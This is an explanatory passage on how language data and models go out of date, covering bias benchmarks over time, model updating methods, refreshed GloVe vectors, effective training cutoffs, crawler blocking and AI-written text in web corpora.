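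*Evaluating Short-Term Temporal Fluctuations of Social Biases in Social Media Data* (2024) applied CrowS-Pairs and a similar benchmark, StereoSet, to successive versions of a model, each trained on tweets up to a later date, from March 2020 to September 2022. The overall scores hardly changed, but scores for individual types of bias, such as religious bias, rose and fell, so a stable total can hide changes that cancel out. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether the attitudes in the tweets changed or only the words, though two and a half years is too short for much of the vocabulary to have become obsolete.

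A better test would have researchers regularly replace outdated words and run the old and new versions on the same model. The difference between the two scores would show how much of an apparent trend comes from the vocabulary. Economists do something similar when they update the basket of goods in a price index.

Old benchmarks may also be a poor guide to which model handles changing language best. Di Bonaventura and colleagues ranked their 20 models on four undated hate-speech benchmarks and compared the rankings with those from the yearly Reddit posts. The correlations ranged from −0.28 to −0.15. With only 20 models, every 90 per cent confidence interval included zero, so the results don't show that benchmark scores predict performance over time, either positively or negatively.

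### Ways of updating a model

For tasks that depend on social meaning, the best evidence supports fine-tuning on recent labelled examples. This teaches the model how people now judge a word, which unlabelled text may not make clear. In the experiment on politicians' tweets, further training of the 2015 model on unlabelled tweets from 2020 raised its score on 2020 tweets from 48.4 to only 50.8, while new labels raised it to 78.0. However, labels also go out of date, so people have to keep producing them. People who label posts containing reclaimed slurs or coded terms also need to know how the groups concerned use those words.

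Continued pretraining improves a model's predictions of new words more than its predictions overall. Lazaridou and colleagues continuously updated their older model on new documents in date order. Its perplexity on new words fell from 110 to 66, but its overall perplexity fell only from 22.45 to 22.17. Adjusting fewer than 200,000 of its 287 million parameters worked almost as well overall as adjusting all of them, so such updates can take little computation. However, the updated model became worse at predicting older text. This is a serious problem for a study that compares old and new documents with the same model, though it matters little for a chatbot.

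Giving the model the date of a text is easy, and Lazaridou and colleagues recommend including dates in training data, although they did not test whether this helps. A date could help a model choose between senses it learned in training, such as the two senses of *gammon*, but it can't supply a sense that appeared after the training cutoff. The experiments that asked modern models to ignore later word meanings showed that dates are unreliable even for senses the model has learned.

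Retrieval works best for facts, because the retrieved passage often contains the answer. Lazaridou and colleagues compared a model trained on news up to the end of 2008 with one trained on news up to the end of 2009. When they supplied the relevant articles, both models scored 0.47 on questions about the news of 2009. In a separate test without supporting articles, accuracy on questions about who held public office in 2019 was lower the older the training text was.

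Retrieval can also correct a model's interpretation of a new word, as the Korean tests show, but connotations are harder to correct. A dictionary entry that defines *gammon* as ham would reinforce the model's mistake, so the program has to find examples from the right period and community. If a post might be reclaiming a slur, the program may also need earlier posts by the same author. None of these experiments shows that retrieval makes a model judge such posts reliably.

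Researchers who only want to measure a trend have another option, which is to leave the model as it is and correct for its errors. They need a random sample of posts from each year, labelled by people who know how the words were used at the time. If r is the share of hostile posts that the model catches in that sample, f the share of other posts it wrongly flags, and m the share of all posts it flags, then the true share of hostile posts is

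h = (m − f) / (r − f)

With GPT-4o's rates for 2022, this gives (0.49 − 0.36) / (0.81 − 0.36), or 29 per cent, instead of the 49 per cent that the model flagged. The correction becomes unstable when r and f are close. It also requires new labels for every period, because error rates from 2017 would give the wrong answer for 2022.

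## Why language data are hard to keep current

The GloVe vectors that Stanford researchers released in 2014 have no entry for *covid*, yet people were still using them a decade later. *A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025) describes updated vectors, which add many recent words but were still trained on a lot of old text.

### What the 2024 vectors gained

Carlson and colleagues trained one set of vectors on Wikipedia as of July 2024 and Gigaword, a collection of newswire articles. They trained a second set on about 220 billion tokens from Dolma, an open collection of web pages, Reddit comments, books and other text. The first set contains over 700,000 words that its 2014 equivalent lacks, including *brexit*, *tiktok*, *nonbinary* and *latinx*. Researchers could not have used the last two as group words with the 2014 vectors.

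Most of the added words are probably not new to English. A word needed only 20 occurrences in a corpus of 11.9 billion tokens to get a vector, so many rare old words must have qualified. The sample of additions to the second set includes *tarboosh*, an old word for a brimless felt hat. Vectors based on so few occurrences are too noisy for measuring attitudes.

To see whether the update helped in practice, the researchers trained software to find names in over 1,000 English-language news articles from 2023, none of them from American outlets. They also compared the vectors' similarities with human ratings of 3,000 word pairs. The table gives F1 scores for names and rank correlations for similarity:

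| Dimensions | Names, 2014 vectors | Names, 2024 vectors | Similarity, 2014 vectors | Similarity, 2024 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50** | 82.1 | 84.6 | 0.652 | 0.637 |
| **100** | 85.3 | 85.6 | 0.681 | 0.672 |
| **200** | 84.4 | 85.7 | 0.710 | 0.688 |
| **300** | 84.5 | 84.9 | 0.737 | 0.690 |

The software labelled *Bolsonaro* as a place when it used the 2014 vectors and as a person when it used the 2024 vectors. The gains from the newer vectors were small at the larger sizes, perhaps because the software was also trained on 2023 articles, which would make up for some of what the old vectors lacked.

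The lower similarity scores matter more for research on change. On another list of rated pairs, the 2024 vectors underestimate the similarity of *river* and *sea* more than the 2014 vectors do. Neither word changed its meaning in those ten years, so the difference must come from the texts or the training. A bias score could change between the two releases for the same reasons.

### How old the newest text is

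Gigaword covers 1994 to 2010. Wikipedia had roughly doubled in size since 2014, so Carlson and colleagues included Gigaword twice to keep the balance between the two sources. By their account, Gigaword makes up about 74 per cent of the corpus behind the first set of "2024" vectors, so most of that text was more than 13 years old when they trained the vectors.

Suppose a word is equally common in both sources, and a new sense accounts for 60 per cent of its uses in Wikipedia and none in the newswire. The new sense then accounts for 16 per cent of its uses in the whole corpus. If the corpus contained only one copy of Gigaword, that share would be 25 per cent.

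The Dolma set is more recent, but 60 billion of its tokens come from C4, a filtered web corpus that ends in 2019. Another 2.3 billion come from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly out-of-copyright books. Carlson and colleagues describe this part as running up to 2023, which is presumably when the text was collected, since the books are much older.

C4 comes from a single release by Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes a copy of part of the public web about once a month. A crawler collects whatever is online when it visits, including pages that nobody has edited for years. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) estimates the age of C4's pages by looking up a million of their addresses in the Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, and taking the date each was first recorded. About 92 per cent of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019, and some were 10 to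 20 years older than the crawl. These dates are rough because the Archive had recorded only about 65 per cent of the addresses and sometimes finds a page months after it appears.

Most web corpora do not record when their text was written. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) notes that the dates in several large corpora, including C4, show when a document was added to the collection. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) sampled 490,000 English-language pages from 49 crawls and found a publication date in only about 10 to 15 per cent of the pages. Researchers who treat the crawl date as the date of writing will underestimate recent changes in meaning, because old pages remain in every new crawl.

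Changes in the crawler can instead make the language seem to change faster than it did. In 2017, Common Crawl began to collect pages linked to the million most popular sites. Thomas and colleagues found that the number of sites doubled in one corpus built from these crawls and tripled in two others, and that the mix of subjects changed more sharply that year than in any other. A word's embedding could shift because the collection changed, as with the growing share of scientific books in Google Books.

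Edited text adds a further delay because, as Carlson and colleagues explain, slang takes time to spread from social media to Wikipedia. *Situationship* and *brainrot* have vectors in the Dolma set, which includes Reddit, but not in the Wikipedia set. *Skibidi* is in the Wikipedia set but not the Dolma set, probably because the Dolma text ends earlier.

Books can take even longer to enter a historical corpus because someone has to select, scan and check them. COHA did not add texts from the 2010s until 2021. Hamilton and colleagues' decade vectors end in the 1990s for Google Books and the 2000s for COHA, so researchers cannot use them to study the period when social media became part of ordinary life.

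### Stated and effective cutoffs

Researchers who use a language model as a record of recent usage usually rely on the developer's stated cutoff date. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested how well these dates describe what a model has learned. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on every version. They treated the month with the lowest perplexity as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

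The RedPajama model's training text included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model best predicted versions of articles from mid-2019. When Cheng and colleagues searched the training text, they found that over 80 per cent of the Wikipedia documents predated 2023. New crawls had picked up old copies of articles, and the software that removes duplicates had missed copies with small differences, such as changed spacing or citation numbers. Another model's developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the training text still contained copies from other sites, and the model best predicted versions from around January 2020.

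Models trained on a collection called the Pile matched their stated date because the collection included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, which outweighed the older versions. Repetition makes the 2024 GloVe vectors less current, because the source that appears twice in their training data is the old newswire.

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, estimated cutoffs from what models could answer. From about 8,400 questions that a language model had drafted from news articles, they selected 1,713 about unpredictable events between 2021 and 2025. They then looked for dates after which a model's answers became much worse:

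| Model | Stated cutoff | Dates when answers became worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Grok-4** | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | July 2024 | September 2023 |

Claude Sonnet 4's score dropped twice, first from 1.25 to 0.93 on a two-point scale and then almost to zero. Testing a model to find its cutoff is more reliable than asking it. When asked, GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before its answers got worse.

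A drop doesn't prove that the training text ended on that date. People keep writing about an event for years, so any training text contains less about the months just before it ended. Some models also refuse to answer questions about recent events that their training text may have covered.

Some evidence suggests that models are up to date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tests which year a model treats as the present by checking whether it continues "In [year] there" with a past, present or future verb. That year matched the end of the training data. But a model can use verb tenses correctly for 2023 even if most of what it learned about a subject comes from 2019. Researchers studying attitudes toward a group need to know when the texts about that group were written, which they cannot infer from a general cutoff.

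### Sites that no longer share their text

Recent text is also becoming harder to collect because website owners object to AI companies using it for training. Many use a robots.txt file to list the crawlers they do not want. *terms.txt* (2026) cites figures showing that restrictions on AI crawlers were almost non-existent in the main training corpora in April 2023, but a year later covered over 5 per cent of all tokens and more than a quarter of tokens from the best-maintained sites.

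Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) report in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* that 9.5 per cent of the million most visited websites barred Common Crawl by September 2025. News outlets are stricter, but their restrictions vary widely. Among outlets that a media-rating site considers highly factual, 55.4 per cent barred OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 3.7 per cent of those rated low for factual accuracy. The figure was 58 per cent for politically neutral outlets and 4.1 per cent for right-leaning ones.

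A web corpus can become more partisan even if every site keeps the same tone. Suppose neutral newspapers supply half of the articles about immigrants in one year and a quarter in a later year, after many have blocked the crawler. If the remaining articles come from more hostile sites, the vector for *immigrants* will move towards those of negative words. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti observed a shift of this kind in FineWeb, an English corpus drawn from Common Crawl. The share of its text from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46 per cent in 2020 to 0.26 per cent in 2025, while the share from hyperpartisan sources rose. The share of text that a model rated as educational also rose slightly, so they did not find a general decline in quality.

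Blocking also makes older results harder to repeat. In an educational version of FineWeb, more than 20 per cent of the text collected before 2024 came from sites that had barred Common Crawl by August 2025. Cheng and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has removed *New York Times* articles from recent releases and stopped collecting them. Several studies of social attitudes depend on that newspaper, and anyone extending them now has to find another source for its recent articles.

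The Internet Archive faces similar restrictions. Lozo (2026) reported in *Fortune* in April that 241 sites, including the *New York Times* and *USA Today*, were blocking its crawler. By June, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026), more than 340 American local news sites were limiting what it could save. If nobody else keeps dated copies of those pages, later researchers will not be able to recover the missing text.

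### AI-written text in the record

Robyn Speer stopped updating wordfreq, a free database of word frequencies in many languages, and its data end in 2021. The first reason Speer gives in *Why wordfreq will not be updated* is that AI-written text has contaminated the web, so that nobody has "reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans". Speer also cites restricted access to data, since X does not offer its raw data and Reddit replaced its free public archives with expensive licences. In addition, Speer did not want the project to help AI companies.

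Later measurements support much of that concern. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl releases and corrected for the errors of the AI detectors they used. In the Pew study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) applied one of the same detectors to English pages without such a correction. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, examined only newly published English pages. All three count text that AI edited as well as text it wrote:

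| Pages | Date | Share with AI text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All languages** | August 2026 | 24% | Visokay and colleagues |
| **English only** | August 2026 | 33% | Visokay and colleagues |
| **English** | July 2026 | 10% | Bestvater and colleagues |
| **English, dated after ChatGPT's release** | July 2026 | 35% | Pew Research Center |
| **English, newly published** | mid-2025 | 35% | Dolezal and colleagues |

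The two figures for English pages in the summer of 2026 differ by a factor of three. Visokay and colleagues adjusted for AI text that the detectors missed and left out pages with under 500 characters of main text, which may explain part of the difference. Their correction is imperfect, since their estimates of the AI share still reach 4.9 per cent for some groups of pages in 2019, when hardly anyone was publishing text from language models. The exact level is uncertain, but both studies show a clear rise since 2022.

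AI text can change measured attitudes because it differs in tone from human text. Dolezal and colleagues found an average positive sentiment score of 0.70 for pages with AI text and 0.34 for other pages. If the first kind grew from nothing to 35 per cent of new pages, the average would rise from 0.34 to

0.35 × 0.70 + 0.65 × 0.34 = 0.47

although no human writer had become more positive. Some of the difference may come from subject matter, since companies may use AI most for advertising. The pages with AI text were also more alike in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.070 against 0.053, so words might seem to have narrower uses as AI text spreads.

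Chatbots can also change how often particular attribute words appear. Bestvater and colleagues examined pages published after ChatGPT's release and counted words that chatbots favour, including *vibrant*, *valuable* and *enduring*. The combined frequency of these words rose from 12 to 26 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and early 2026. Most of the rise came within the first year, when few pages could have qualified for the sample, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Even so, if chatbots often call immigrant neighbourhoods *vibrant*, the vector for *immigrant* will move towards a positive word without any change in public opinion.

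AI-generated text probably also makes language appear to change more slowly than it does. A model reproduces the usage in its training text, much of which is years old, so a page it writes in 2026 can repeat associations that people have since abandoned.

Deleting every page that a detector flags would not fully solve the problem of AI text in web data, because detectors can disagree. In a Pew comparison, two detectors from the same company agreed on 96 per cent of pages, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.61. Choosing sources with little AI text is more reliable. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text appears on about 6 per cent of pages on American government and university domains and 30 per cent on .com domains. They also cite a study that found it in about 9 per cent of American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025. But government pages and newspapers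 cover different subjects from the rest of the web, so using only those sources narrows what researchers can measure.

### How often to refresh

Some words change their use quickly enough to justify new vectors every year or two. Noble, Sayeed and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic shift in social networks*, compared comments from 2015 and 2017 in 45 Reddit communities, leaving a gap of one year between the two samples. They also made ten shuffled control corpora for each community, and scored each word by how far its real change exceeded the change in those:

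score = (d − m) / ( s √(1 + 1/n) )

Here d is the word's distance between 2015 and 2017, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of its distances in the shuffled samples, and n is the number of samples (ten). A score above 4.78 indicates a real change with 99.95 per cent confidence.

Before the correction, the terms with the largest distances in the Toronto community included *possibly*, *definitely* and the semicolon. After it, the top five were *2016*, *rentals*, *foreign*, *admission* and *screening*. *Foreign* had previously ranked 1,414th. Its dictionary meaning surely stayed the same, but people in Toronto had begun using it to discuss different things. A study of attitudes to foreigners would need to examine that change, but vectors trained on a whole decade would mostly hide it.

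Updating language data frequently requires enough text from each period. Each Toronto sample had 5.4 million tokens, which gives about 250 occurrences of *foreign* and only 65 of *screening*. Researchers would have to combine several years of text to study rarer words. Noble and colleagues also found that a community's size, stability and social connections did not predict on their own how quickly word meanings changed, so there is no simple way to decide which communities need the most frequent updates.

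Retraining on a whole web crawl every year would do less to keep word vectors current than it might seem. Pew's figures give a rough estimate of how much of a crawl is new. Suppose 35 per cent of pages published since ChatGPT's release contain AI text, and the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of older pages. For 10 per cent of all pages to be flagged, about 26 per cent must date from the three and a half years since the release. This assumes that pages with publication dates are typical, which they may not be. But if the estimate is roughly right, only about 7 per cent of a crawl is new each year, and older pages would still have the most influence on the vectors.

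A program can instead continue training an existing model on each new release, but Lazaridou and colleagues found that the model then becomes worse at predicting older text. *TiC-LM* (2025) reports that developers have to mix old text back in to prevent this, which makes the model less representative of any one period.

New vectors can replace old ones in software that recognises names, but researchers measuring a trend also have to keep the old method running. Carlson and colleagues recorded the tokenizer, vocabulary threshold, random seeds and Wikipedia copy they used, but the 2014 release lacked careful documentation of its data and preprocessing. So nobody can apply exactly the same procedure to newer text, and any difference between a 2014 score and a 2024 score also reflects differences in procedure.

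### What a comparable series would need

To measure attitudes with a series of word vectors, researchers would have to train the vectors on text whose date of writing is known. Newspapers, parliamentary debates and forum comments are usually dated. Wikipedia keeps every revision of its articles, so researchers could train on the sentences added in a given year instead of on the entire encyclopedia. They would also have to remove reposted copies of old text, including slightly altered ones.

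Researchers should keep the sources and their proportions the same from year to year. When a newspaper blocks access or a platform closes, they can recalculate the results for earlier years without that source and check whether the trend changes. They should also record how much AI text each source probably contains and which detector produced the estimate.

Some changes of method are unavoidable. Researchers can then apply both the old and the new method to the same year's text. Suppose a bias score falls in these invented data:

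| Year of text | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| **2014** | 0.10 | – |
| **2020** | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| **2024** | – | 0.04 |

Adding the falls within each method, 0.02 and 0.01, gives a total fall of 0.03. Comparing 0.10 directly with 0.04 gives a fall of 0.06 because the new method scores the same 2020 text 0.03 lower. The adjustment works only if the two methods differ by about the same amount in other years, so a longer overlap would be safer.

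Some language models already come in dated series. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists TiMaGPT, with one model for each year from 2011 to 2022, and ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, with yearly versions from 1999 to 2024. Their developers wanted forecasting models trained without text from after a given date, so each model can learn from all the text available up to that date. This reduces the influence of any single new year, as it does in historical models that share most of their training text.

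Because GloVe works from co-occurrence counts, researchers could share such a series even when copyright prevents them from publishing the texts. They can add the counts from different sources:

X = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + …

Each X on the right is the table of counts for one source in one year, and w is the weight a researcher gives that table. Carlson and colleagues have already merged tables this way for the parts of Dolma. If a project published a table for every source and year, other researchers could leave out a source with too much AI text, or combine several years to study a rare word. They would not be able to read the original passages, as is also true of Google's word counts.
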